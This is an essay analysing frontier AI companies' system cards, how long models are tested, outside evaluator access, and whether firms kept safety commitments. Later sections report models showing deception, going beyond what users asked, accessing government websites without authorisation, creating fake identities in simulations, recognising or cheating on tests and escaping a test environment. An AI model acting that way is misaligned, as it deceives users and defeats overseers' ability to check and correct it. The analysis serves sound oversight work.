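A company can document a test fully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). A company typically argues that its model scored too low on certain tests to be dangerous. This argument holds only if the score is close to the best the model can do and the company has good reason to think that a model with that score is safe. Stein-Perlman found both assumptions poorly supported.

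Many of the scores were high. On three of OpenAI's four biological tests, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, the point at which scores can hardly rise further. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 had not crossed its threshold, without explaining how it reached that judgement from the scores. OpenAI's deep research tool solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said that this was not enough to be dangerous, but did not say what score would be.

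Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman gives more striking examples of weak elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Google DeepMind raised one of its scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose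 from 5% to 100%.

Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests had not established it. Stein-Perlman also acknowledged that he had picked the examples to make a point, because the companies disclose too little for a systematic study. The examples prove that large errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from ordinary benchmarks, with about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Few of these benchmarks test for dangerous abilities, but there is no obvious reason why tests that do would be less sensitive to method.

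Better elicitation would reduce the problem but not remove it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot set an upper limit, because someone may always find a better elicitation method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out specific harmful capabilities. A safety claim based on low scores therefore needs a margin for what the testers missed and a justification for its size.

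### Possible replies

Companies can fairly answer that some details would help attackers. A sample question might name a pathogen, and a full account of successful elicitation might teach someone how to misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that secrecy may reduce this risk but makes evaluations harder to verify and compare. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the report. Under STREAM, such a statement earns the same credit as publishing the details.

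This defence is much weaker for thresholds. Attackers would gain very little from learning that a company would have reached a different conclusion if its model had outscored most experts.

Another reply is that no single score should decide whether a model is dangerous, because experts have to weigh many kinds of evidence. Reed and colleagues agree that this can be justified while the science is young. They suggest that a company publish in advance an example of results that together would indicate a much higher risk, without committing to act on it. This would leave room for judgement but make it harder to explain away bad results afterwards.

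One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* defended Anthropic's high thresholds. The commenter argued that tests at the time did not require long memory or continued learning, so a model could do well on them and still be little use in a real project. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic would then consider one of its models possibly dangerous and another safe. The argument is also less convincing now, because less than a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview was finding unknown flaws in major operating systems and writing working attacks without human guidance.

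In a follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and instead argued that their safeguards would prevent misuse. Weak elicitation matters less once a company assumes the danger is present, although it still matters for the next threshold up.

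The evidence then has to show that the safeguards work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, recommends in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies report results both with and without safeguards and test how well the safeguards withstand attack. Meta's assessment of chemical and biological risk from Muse Spark roughly matches this recommendation. Meta rated the risk high without safeguards and moderate or lower with them.

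Stein-Perlman himself did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or releases, and was not convinced that governments would use them either. If he is right, a better card would improve outsiders' understanding more than anyone's decisions.

### Scoring one card

The checklist below applies eight questions from these methods to Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 4.7, as the Future of Life Institute summarised them. Each answer earns zero, one or two points. Reader A gives credit for what Anthropic reported doing, while Reader B gives full credit only for details that would let an outsider check the conclusion.

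| Question | Evidence in the institute's summary | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic link its tests to particular threats? | Yes, to known or novel weapons | 2 | 2 |
| Did it test the released version? | Yes in the final round; it also used several earlier snapshots | 2 | 1 |
| Did it try hard to bring out the model's abilities? | Extended reasoning, specialist tools, versions that do not refuse | 2 | 1 |
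| Did it give baselines? | Expert scoring and other models | 2 | 1 |
| Did it justify its thresholds? | Experts' findings and a comparison with Mythos Preview; no deciding score | 1 | 0 |
| Did it measure how much the model helps people? | Not for this model; two trials for Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Did outsiders test this area? | Eleven expert testers and a partner company; the UK AI Security Institute tested other areas | 1 | 0 |
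| Did it disclose outsiders' financial and other ties? | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | | 11 | 5 |

The readers agree on the facts but on only two of the eight scores. Their most interesting disagreement is over thresholds. Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model could help make known weapons, so it applied strong protections. Reader A thinks that deserves credit because Anthropic did not rely on the model scoring low.

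Anthropic also concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, partly because it trailed Mythos Preview on both tasks in a test of biological design. Reader B objects that this proves little unless Mythos Preview was safely below the threshold. Stein-Perlman found the same flaw in the comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Reader A points out that Anthropic had separate evidence. Its experts found that the model was weak at novel approaches and needed a lot of guidance to produce a catastrophic plan.

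The readers also disagree about whether trials of Opus 4.6 should count. The trials are useful evidence about a similar model, but they may understate how much Opus 4.7 helps if it is more capable.

Reading the full card more closely could settle some of these differences, such as which snapshot produced which score. For the rest, trackers need written rules, such as when to count results from an earlier model. Reed and colleagues had two analysts score most of their evaluations separately, settled disagreements in meetings and invited the companies to object. They still thought reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores. A tracker should therefore publish the score and the reason for each question, because a total of 11 or 5 alone would not show that both readers had the same evidence.

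## Estimating how long a model was tested

A system card can describe every test in detail without giving the start and end dates of testing. Outsiders can't work out how long each model was tested from the release interval alone, because developers often have several models under way at once and outsiders can't see how many are being tested in parallel.

### Little's law

A rule from the mathematics of queues makes the relationship exact. John Little proved in 1961 that, over the long run, the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For a developer with a steady flow of models, this becomes:

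average testing time = average number of models in testing ÷ release rate

Suppose a company releases 12 models in 360 days and has two models in testing on an average day. It accumulates 2 × 360 = 720 model-days of testing, or 60 days per model. If its test teams instead have one model to work on half the time and none the rest of the time, the average is half a model, and the total falls to 180 model-days, or 15 days per model. Customers would see the same release schedule in both cases.

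One release a month is close to OpenAI's actual pace. Counting same-day releases as one, the company released models nine times between 3 March and 26 October 2026, an average of once every 29.6 days. The median interval was 23 days, but the mean is the right figure here because Little's law uses the average rate. OpenAI released flagship models about every 61 days.

| Average number of models in testing | Testing time at one release every 30 days | Testing time at one release every 60 days |
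|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 2 | 60 days | 120 days |
| 4 | 120 days | 240 days |

A company can release models more often without shortening its tests. If it goes from one release every 60 days to one every 30 days, it can still test each model for 60 days by doubling the number it tests at once. It would need more staff and computing power, or more efficient tests.

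The formula gives only an average, and testing times can vary widely between models. A company could test its flagship for four months and a small model for a week. The formula also assumes that models enter testing as fast as they leave. If a company is starting more models than it finishes, the formula overstates testing time because it counts days spent on models that have not been released yet. Abandoned models also make the estimate too high. If the company in the example had also tested and dropped three models, 15 models would have shared the 720 model-days, for an average of 48 days instead of 60.

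In September 2026, outsiders could partly tell how many models OpenAI had in progress. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, noted that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could largely train it within a week. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the plan, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. OpenAI had therefore probably been testing at least two models at once. Two models in testing and one release every 30 days would imply 60 days of testing each, but a single week is poor evidence for a long-run average.

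### What outside access and published dates can bound

The time an outside evaluator has access to a model before release gives a minimum estimate of the testing period, because a version fit for testing must have existed when the evaluator received it. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint one week before release. OpenAI may have begun its own tests much earlier in both cases.

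An access period also covers only the risks that the evaluator examined. METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment, its persuasive abilities or its potential for misuse, including with biological weapons. METR's four weeks of access therefore don't indicate how long anyone spent testing in those areas. Across the industry, outside reviewers have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

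The evidence for 2026 models is mostly indirect. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch. OpenAI said its external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests needed to check this. Even if the institute received the model months earlier, it had too little time with the final safeguards, or inadequate access to them, to verify that they worked.

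| Model | Outside tester | What is public | What it establishes about testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Access to an earlier checkpoint one week before release | A testable version existed for at least a week |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK AI Security Institute | Access only after release | Nothing about Google's own tests |
| GPT-5 | METR | Access four weeks before release | A testable version existed for at least four weeks |
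| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | No proper test of the final safeguards | No number of days |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | Report published 25 days after first outside access | No number of days, without the dates of the tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Final report sent to OpenAI four days before release | These tests ended at least four days before release; their start is unknown |

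Dates in system cards and company announcements can also give a minimum. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally at least five weeks before partners received the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, apparently because of concerns about hacking. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had run additional evaluations since it first thought the model might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and referred to work over the past several weeks. If that first assessment came before the August announcement, as seems likely, OpenAI had at least 24 days for extra tests before outsiders got access on 3 September.

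The maximum testing time is harder to find. Nobody can test the released version before it exists, so the date of its final checkpoint would set an upper limit on how long that exact version was tested. But developers seldom publish that date, and testing of earlier, similar versions could have started before it.

The AI Safety Index uses a more systematic source, a Future of Life Institute survey of companies that includes six questions on external safety testing before deployment. For the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The answers are self-reported. Because these questions concern outside testers, an answer of "three weeks" would be a minimum for a company's testing as a whole, like METR's access periods. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the releases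 of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Calendar days, staff hours and computing effort

Readers can't convert staff hours into calendar days without knowing the size of the team, and they can't convert computing effort without knowing how many runs took place at once. For example, an evaluator might want to run a two-hour hacking test 1,000 times. This would take 10 hours with enough computing power for 200 runs at once, but 400 hours, or almost 17 days, if the developer allowed only five at once. The evaluator would end up with the same data either way.

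Adding people and machines does not shorten every kind of test. A trial in which novices spend three weeks in a laboratory takes three weeks, however many people the company enrols. The weeks of staff use that exposed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour would also have been hard to shorten. Calendar time is most informative for tests like these, while the number of runs and the testers' methods are more informative for a set of automated questions.

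### What testers have told reporters

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper relied mainly on eight unnamed people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

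OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its critics also objected that some tests used earlier checkpoints instead of the released models. OpenAI said the two were basically identical.

The figure for GPT-4 is credible, because OpenAI's system card dates the end of training to August 2022, seven months before release. But OpenAI spent part of those months improving the model's behaviour, so it spent less than seven months purely on tests. The figure for o3 is the time some testers received, and OpenAI may have worked on the model for longer. The article's eight sources make it likely that many testers did get less time, but the article does not establish that OpenAI tested o3 for only a few days in total. Access periods also did not keep shrinking for everyone, since METR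 had four weeks with GPT-5 that summer.

A year later, testers across the industry made similar complaints. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 24 July 2026), some testers reported that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several often had to share one connection to a model with a cap on its use, so they soon reached the cap and could not run large evaluations before the release date. Bigger tests also need more computing power, which is making some of them too expensive to build.

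The article doesn't say how many testers had lost time, which companies had given them less or which models they were testing. Testers who want more access have a reason to complain, but some may have played down the problem to avoid upsetting the companies. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that outside testing depends on companies volunteering access, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". The article is good evidence that short access periods were still occurring in mid-2026, but it doesn't provide enough information to calculate the average access period.

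### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies rarely announce that a model has failed its safety tests. OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was abandoning the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve substantially on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The new model was more persistent, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions. An agent with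 both faults might do something its user never approved and then conceal it.

In the week before the decision, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Its annual developer conference was due to open the day after the decision. Some press reports called the decision a delay and others a cancellation. According to the clearest account, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI dropped that version but said it would build future GPT-6 models on the same underlying model while working on the faults.

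The episode shows that OpenAI ran alignment tests early enough for the results to stop a launch. The company confirmed its decision at least three days before the earliest possible October release date, and perhaps several weeks before the planned one. It also accepted the risk of losing customers. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He thinks some people will dismiss the announcement as a way to generate interest, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI would have had easier ways to get publicity.

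The public statements do not include the dates of the tests, the scores, the level the model had to reach, or whether OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were longer or stricter than usual. Nobody can work out how often models fail, because some may have failed without a newspaper finding out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said outsiders could not yet tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

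On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute published findings that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning. When the findings were published, GPT-6 Astra had been available to some outsiders for 25 days. The contrast suggests that the models OpenAI does release can also have serious faults of this kind, but without the dates of the institute's tests, we can't tell whether OpenAI knew about them at launch.

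OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the withdrawal. If it began work on the model only after the withdrawal, retraining and testing together took at most 50 days. But it might have started earlier, as it was already working on GPT-6.1 when it released GPT-6.

### Anthropic's delay and its outside evaluators

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved pre-training from November to January. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it during those six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described the change as a delay to the model's release.

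Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular security incident or concern prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. If 100 people each worked 40 hours a week for six weeks, they would contribute 24,000 hours. Some of that work might produce better tests for the next model, but the company might still test that model for only a week.

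The delay may well lengthen the gap before Anthropic's next major release. If the company only started six weeks later, someone using the release interval to measure testing would then wrongly conclude that it had tested the new model for six weeks longer.

Amodei disclosed two other decisions that bear more directly on testing. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse-detection classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with this pause. The company had also restricted staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei does not name the models or say how long either restriction lasted.

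Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. That is 14 times as long as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before internal use. But the rule is experimental and covers only one kind of internal use. It also requires the company to wait, but not necessarily to test the model throughout that period.

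The offer to evaluators may matter more to outsiders than any of the delays. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with "employee-like access". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that the company had begun working with them by November. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators with this access could learn when Anthropic saved each checkpoint, when tests began and how many models were in testing at once. They could also see models that the company decided not to release.

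Arguing for embedded evaluators in September, Amodei wrote that although Anthropic's reports are hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators will help trackers only if the evaluators can publish what they find, including dates.

Neither company's announcement is a good sample of normal practice, because both came during a public campaign by AI executives for slower development, when companies had more reason than usual to publicise restraint. The announcements are evidence that developers can choose to hold a model back, but it is still unknown how long either company normally tests a model.

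### When a short test is enough

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is reasonable in principle. A team that spent months building a test for one model can run it on the next in hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and automated attacks on the model's safeguards. Neither requires staff to start again with each release, and software can run both around the clock.

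Developers can sometimes reuse the results as well as the tests. GPT-5 had a "pro" setting that ran several lines of reasoning in parallel. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated its safety results for the ordinary reasoning model as strong proxies for the pro setting and did not run the evaluations again. It therefore spent almost no time testing the pro setting on those evaluations, even though it had relevant evidence. Whether that evidence was sufficient depends on how much the extra reasoning changed what the model could do.

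A short test is easiest to defend when the new model differs little from one the developer has already studied at length, and when that earlier model was comfortably below any dangerous level. New abilities make a short test hardest to defend, because old tests cannot cover behaviour nobody had thought to look for. Barez says of GPT-6.1 Astra that training a model until it passes the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement holds in other situations, which rerunning the old tests would not provide.

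A long test can also be weak. An evaluator with rate-limited access may collect less data in a month than the developer's staff do in a weekend. Chan warned that models increasingly cheat on tests and can learn to recognise them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, running the same test for another three weeks will reveal little about how it behaves outside tests.

Mistakes in a test's set-up can also go unnoticed for a long time. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected health benchmark scores that were wrong because it had misconfigured the evaluation. More days of testing would have helped only if someone had used them to check the configuration. A test's design can also limit what it finds. Baronchelli's research suggests that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests on single agents do not predict, so a company could spend six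 months testing one agent at a time and miss these behaviors.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, agrees with critics who think release is the wrong point to focus on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Hobbhahn and others want outside tests during training. If that happened, a tracker that measured only the final weeks before release would not count a company's most useful tests.

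### Records that would settle the matter

Developers probably already keep most of the information needed to calculate testing time, since their staff have to know which version they are testing and when results are due. If developers published the following records, outsiders could look up most of what they now have to guess.

| Record | What it would contain | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
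| Version log | The date of each checkpoint sent for testing, and its differences from the released model | Whether the tests covered a version close enough to count |
| Test log | Start and end dates, number of runs, staff hours and computing power for each test | Calendar time and effort, separately |
| Access log | The dates each outside evaluator's access began and ended, with usage caps and active safeguards | How much usable time outsiders had |
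| Decision log | When results reached the people deciding on release, and when they decided | Whether the results came in time to matter |
| Daily count | The number of models in testing, including any the company later abandoned | Average testing time, by Little's law |

A company could alter such records later, so an outside evaluator should confirm the dates. An evaluator can confirm the dates of its own tests from its records of when it first and last used the model. Those records could not confirm the dates of the company's internal tests, but evaluators with employee-like access could compare the internal log with the underlying files. The company could also publish a hash of the log each week, so that anyone who later received the full log could check that nobody had rewritten it.

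The main objection is that competitors could use these records to learn how many unreleased models a company has and when to expect them. The company could delay publishing most of the logs until a model's release. The daily count is more sensitive, but a quarterly average would reveal much less and, together with the number of abandoned models, would still be enough to apply Little's law. For example, if OpenAI had disclosed an average of 1.5 models in testing between 3 March and 26 October, its release rate would imply about 44 days of testing per model, or about 40 if GPT-6.1 Astra is counted.

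## Deciding whether a commitment was broken

A late or sparse model card, or a short test, breaks a commitment only if the company had promised something better. When PauseAI accused Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Stein-Perlman could object that Google had never promised a model card by release day. Anyone who alleges a broken commitment therefore needs to identify the specific wording the company violated.

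### From an observation to a finding

A careful finding takes five steps:

1. Quote the duty from the version in force on the day.
2. Show that it covered this company, this model and this date.
3. Show what the company published or did, and when.
4. Ask the company for its explanation and report the answer.
5. Judge separately whether the company broke the wording of the duty and whether it defeated the purpose.

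The version matters because companies sometimes change a framework without changing its web address or version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that had been replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the best existing ones, and still called it version 1.1.

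The same pledge can also cover different models for different companies. The seven companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than any yet released. For the eight that joined in September, the promises applied to models more powerful than the company's own previous best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A mid-sized new model could therefore be covered if Cohere released it but not if Meta did.

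Asking the company may turn up a document the tracker missed or a reading of the rule the tracker had not considered. The company's answer can also change, as Google's did over Deep Think, so a tracker should date each reply and record any refusal to comment.

A commitment's wording and its purpose need separate verdicts because a developer can satisfy one and not the other. Publishing a complete framework one day late breaks a deadline but does almost no harm. A developer may also meet the deadline with a framework so full of placeholders that readers learn nothing from it.

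A dispute over one of xAI's coding models shows how the steps work.

| Step | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Duty | xAI's framework of 20 August ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty |
| Coverage | xAI released the model about a week later, while the limit was in force |
| What happened | The model's score was 71.9% |
| xAI's answer | The limit did not apply, because the model was designed for coding |
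| Wording | Broken, unless the framework exempted coding models |
| Purpose | Defeated |

In December 2025, the sentence that set the limit referred to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding. xAI's answer is no stronger when judged by the limit's purpose. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act for their users, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, so someone who reads only the current framework will find no limit that Grok Code Fast 1 could have broken.

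### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul Commitment Tracker focuses on one promise, to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the 10 February 2025 deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly met every part of the pledge. The Midas Project also found all the risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

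These grades reflect both whether a framework exists, which anyone can check, and how good it is, which is a matter of judgement. The tracker's creator called the grades an opinionated take and advised readers not to treat them too seriously.

METR avoids that judgement in its list. It links to each published policy, names the signatories that have none, and warns that listing a policy does not endorse it. As a result, the two groups described xAI differently, though both were accurate. On 10 February xAI published a draft that, according to Gallagher, was mostly placeholders. METR listed it as a published policy, marked as a draft, while the Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that had fallen short. xAI published a fuller version on 20 August, 191 days after the deadline.

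Twelve of the twenty companies that have now signed the pledge have published a framework. In METR's early 2025 list, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Zhu also counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, so the six apparently still hadn't published one 19 months after the deadline.

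Those are the clearest breaches on record, because the pledge set a deadline and anyone can see that the document is missing. A signatory's best defence would be that it does not build frontier models. DeepSeek and Alibaba also lack a framework, but they never signed the pledge, so they did not break it.

Both the tracker and METR's list follow whether companies publish frameworks more than whether they publish system cards. A company can appear on METR's list as having published its policy and still release a model without documentation. xAI did this when it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

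The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard has a broader scope, including policy edits that companies did not announce and longer analyses of apparent violations such as the Grok Code Fast 1 case. Zhu notes that Watchtower documents these changes but does not measure how common they are or test whether different people would classify them the same way.

### Two systematic scoring methods

Few outsiders have systematically checked whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to the newness of most frameworks, the shortage of public information and the lack of standardised external audits. Two studies have applied systematic scoring to public documents. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the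 frameworks themselves for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did companies do what they promised? | What do the frameworks commit companies to? |
| Companies | 16 signatories | 12 with a published framework |
| Test | 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the commitments | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
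| Evidence | Companies' own public documents, up to 31 December 2024 | The frameworks alone |
| If there is no evidence | Score of 0 | Score of 0% on that criterion |
| Lowest and highest scores | 13% (Apple), 83% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere), 34% (Anthropic) |
| Median | 50% | 18% |

Two members of Wang's team each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is less agreement than it sounds. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

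In Stelling's study, one researcher scored three of the four areas of risk management and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. They used seven levels, from 0% for a subject the framework does not mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and published a reason for each score. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

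Both studies give a zero when they find nothing, but the zeros mean different things. In Wang's study, a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise in private. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Those zeros are weak evidence of a broken promise, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. A zero for reporting safety evaluations is much stronger evidence, because the company had promised to publish them.

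Under Wang and colleagues' scoring, a company could get full marks for a commitment that did not apply to it, but none for one it had met privately. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

The indicators on public reporting come closest to tracking system cards, but they don't show whether a card was late, because they cover one flagship model per company at a single cut-off date. A card published 87 days after release, as GPT-4o's was, would get the same credit as one published on release day.

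A zero in Stelling's study is easier to interpret, because it means the framework omits the subject. But the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a sparse document may score below a careless one with a detailed document. The low scores also reflect a demanding standard, since a framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would reach only 51%.

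Stelling's scores exclude the six signatories with no framework. Counting them as zeros would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "may" than for "will". Trackers will find it very hard to show that a company that promises only to consider something has broken that promise, so the companies with some of the lowest-scoring frameworks are also the least likely to be found in breach.

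### The allegations against OpenAI under SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibited them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law in two disputes.

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating can trigger safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the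 safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI's defence holds only if both its reading of the rule and its assessment of the model are right. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler all concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card released with the model instead of revising the framework beforehand. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

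Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The facts of the release are hardly in dispute, so the case depends on how freely a company may interpret its own rule when that rule becomes inconvenient. A fair log entry would be "probable breach, disputed", with both interpretations beside it.

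The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model one of three tiers, which determine the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The omission stood out because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

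OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had given much the same description of the two documents when it published the newer one.

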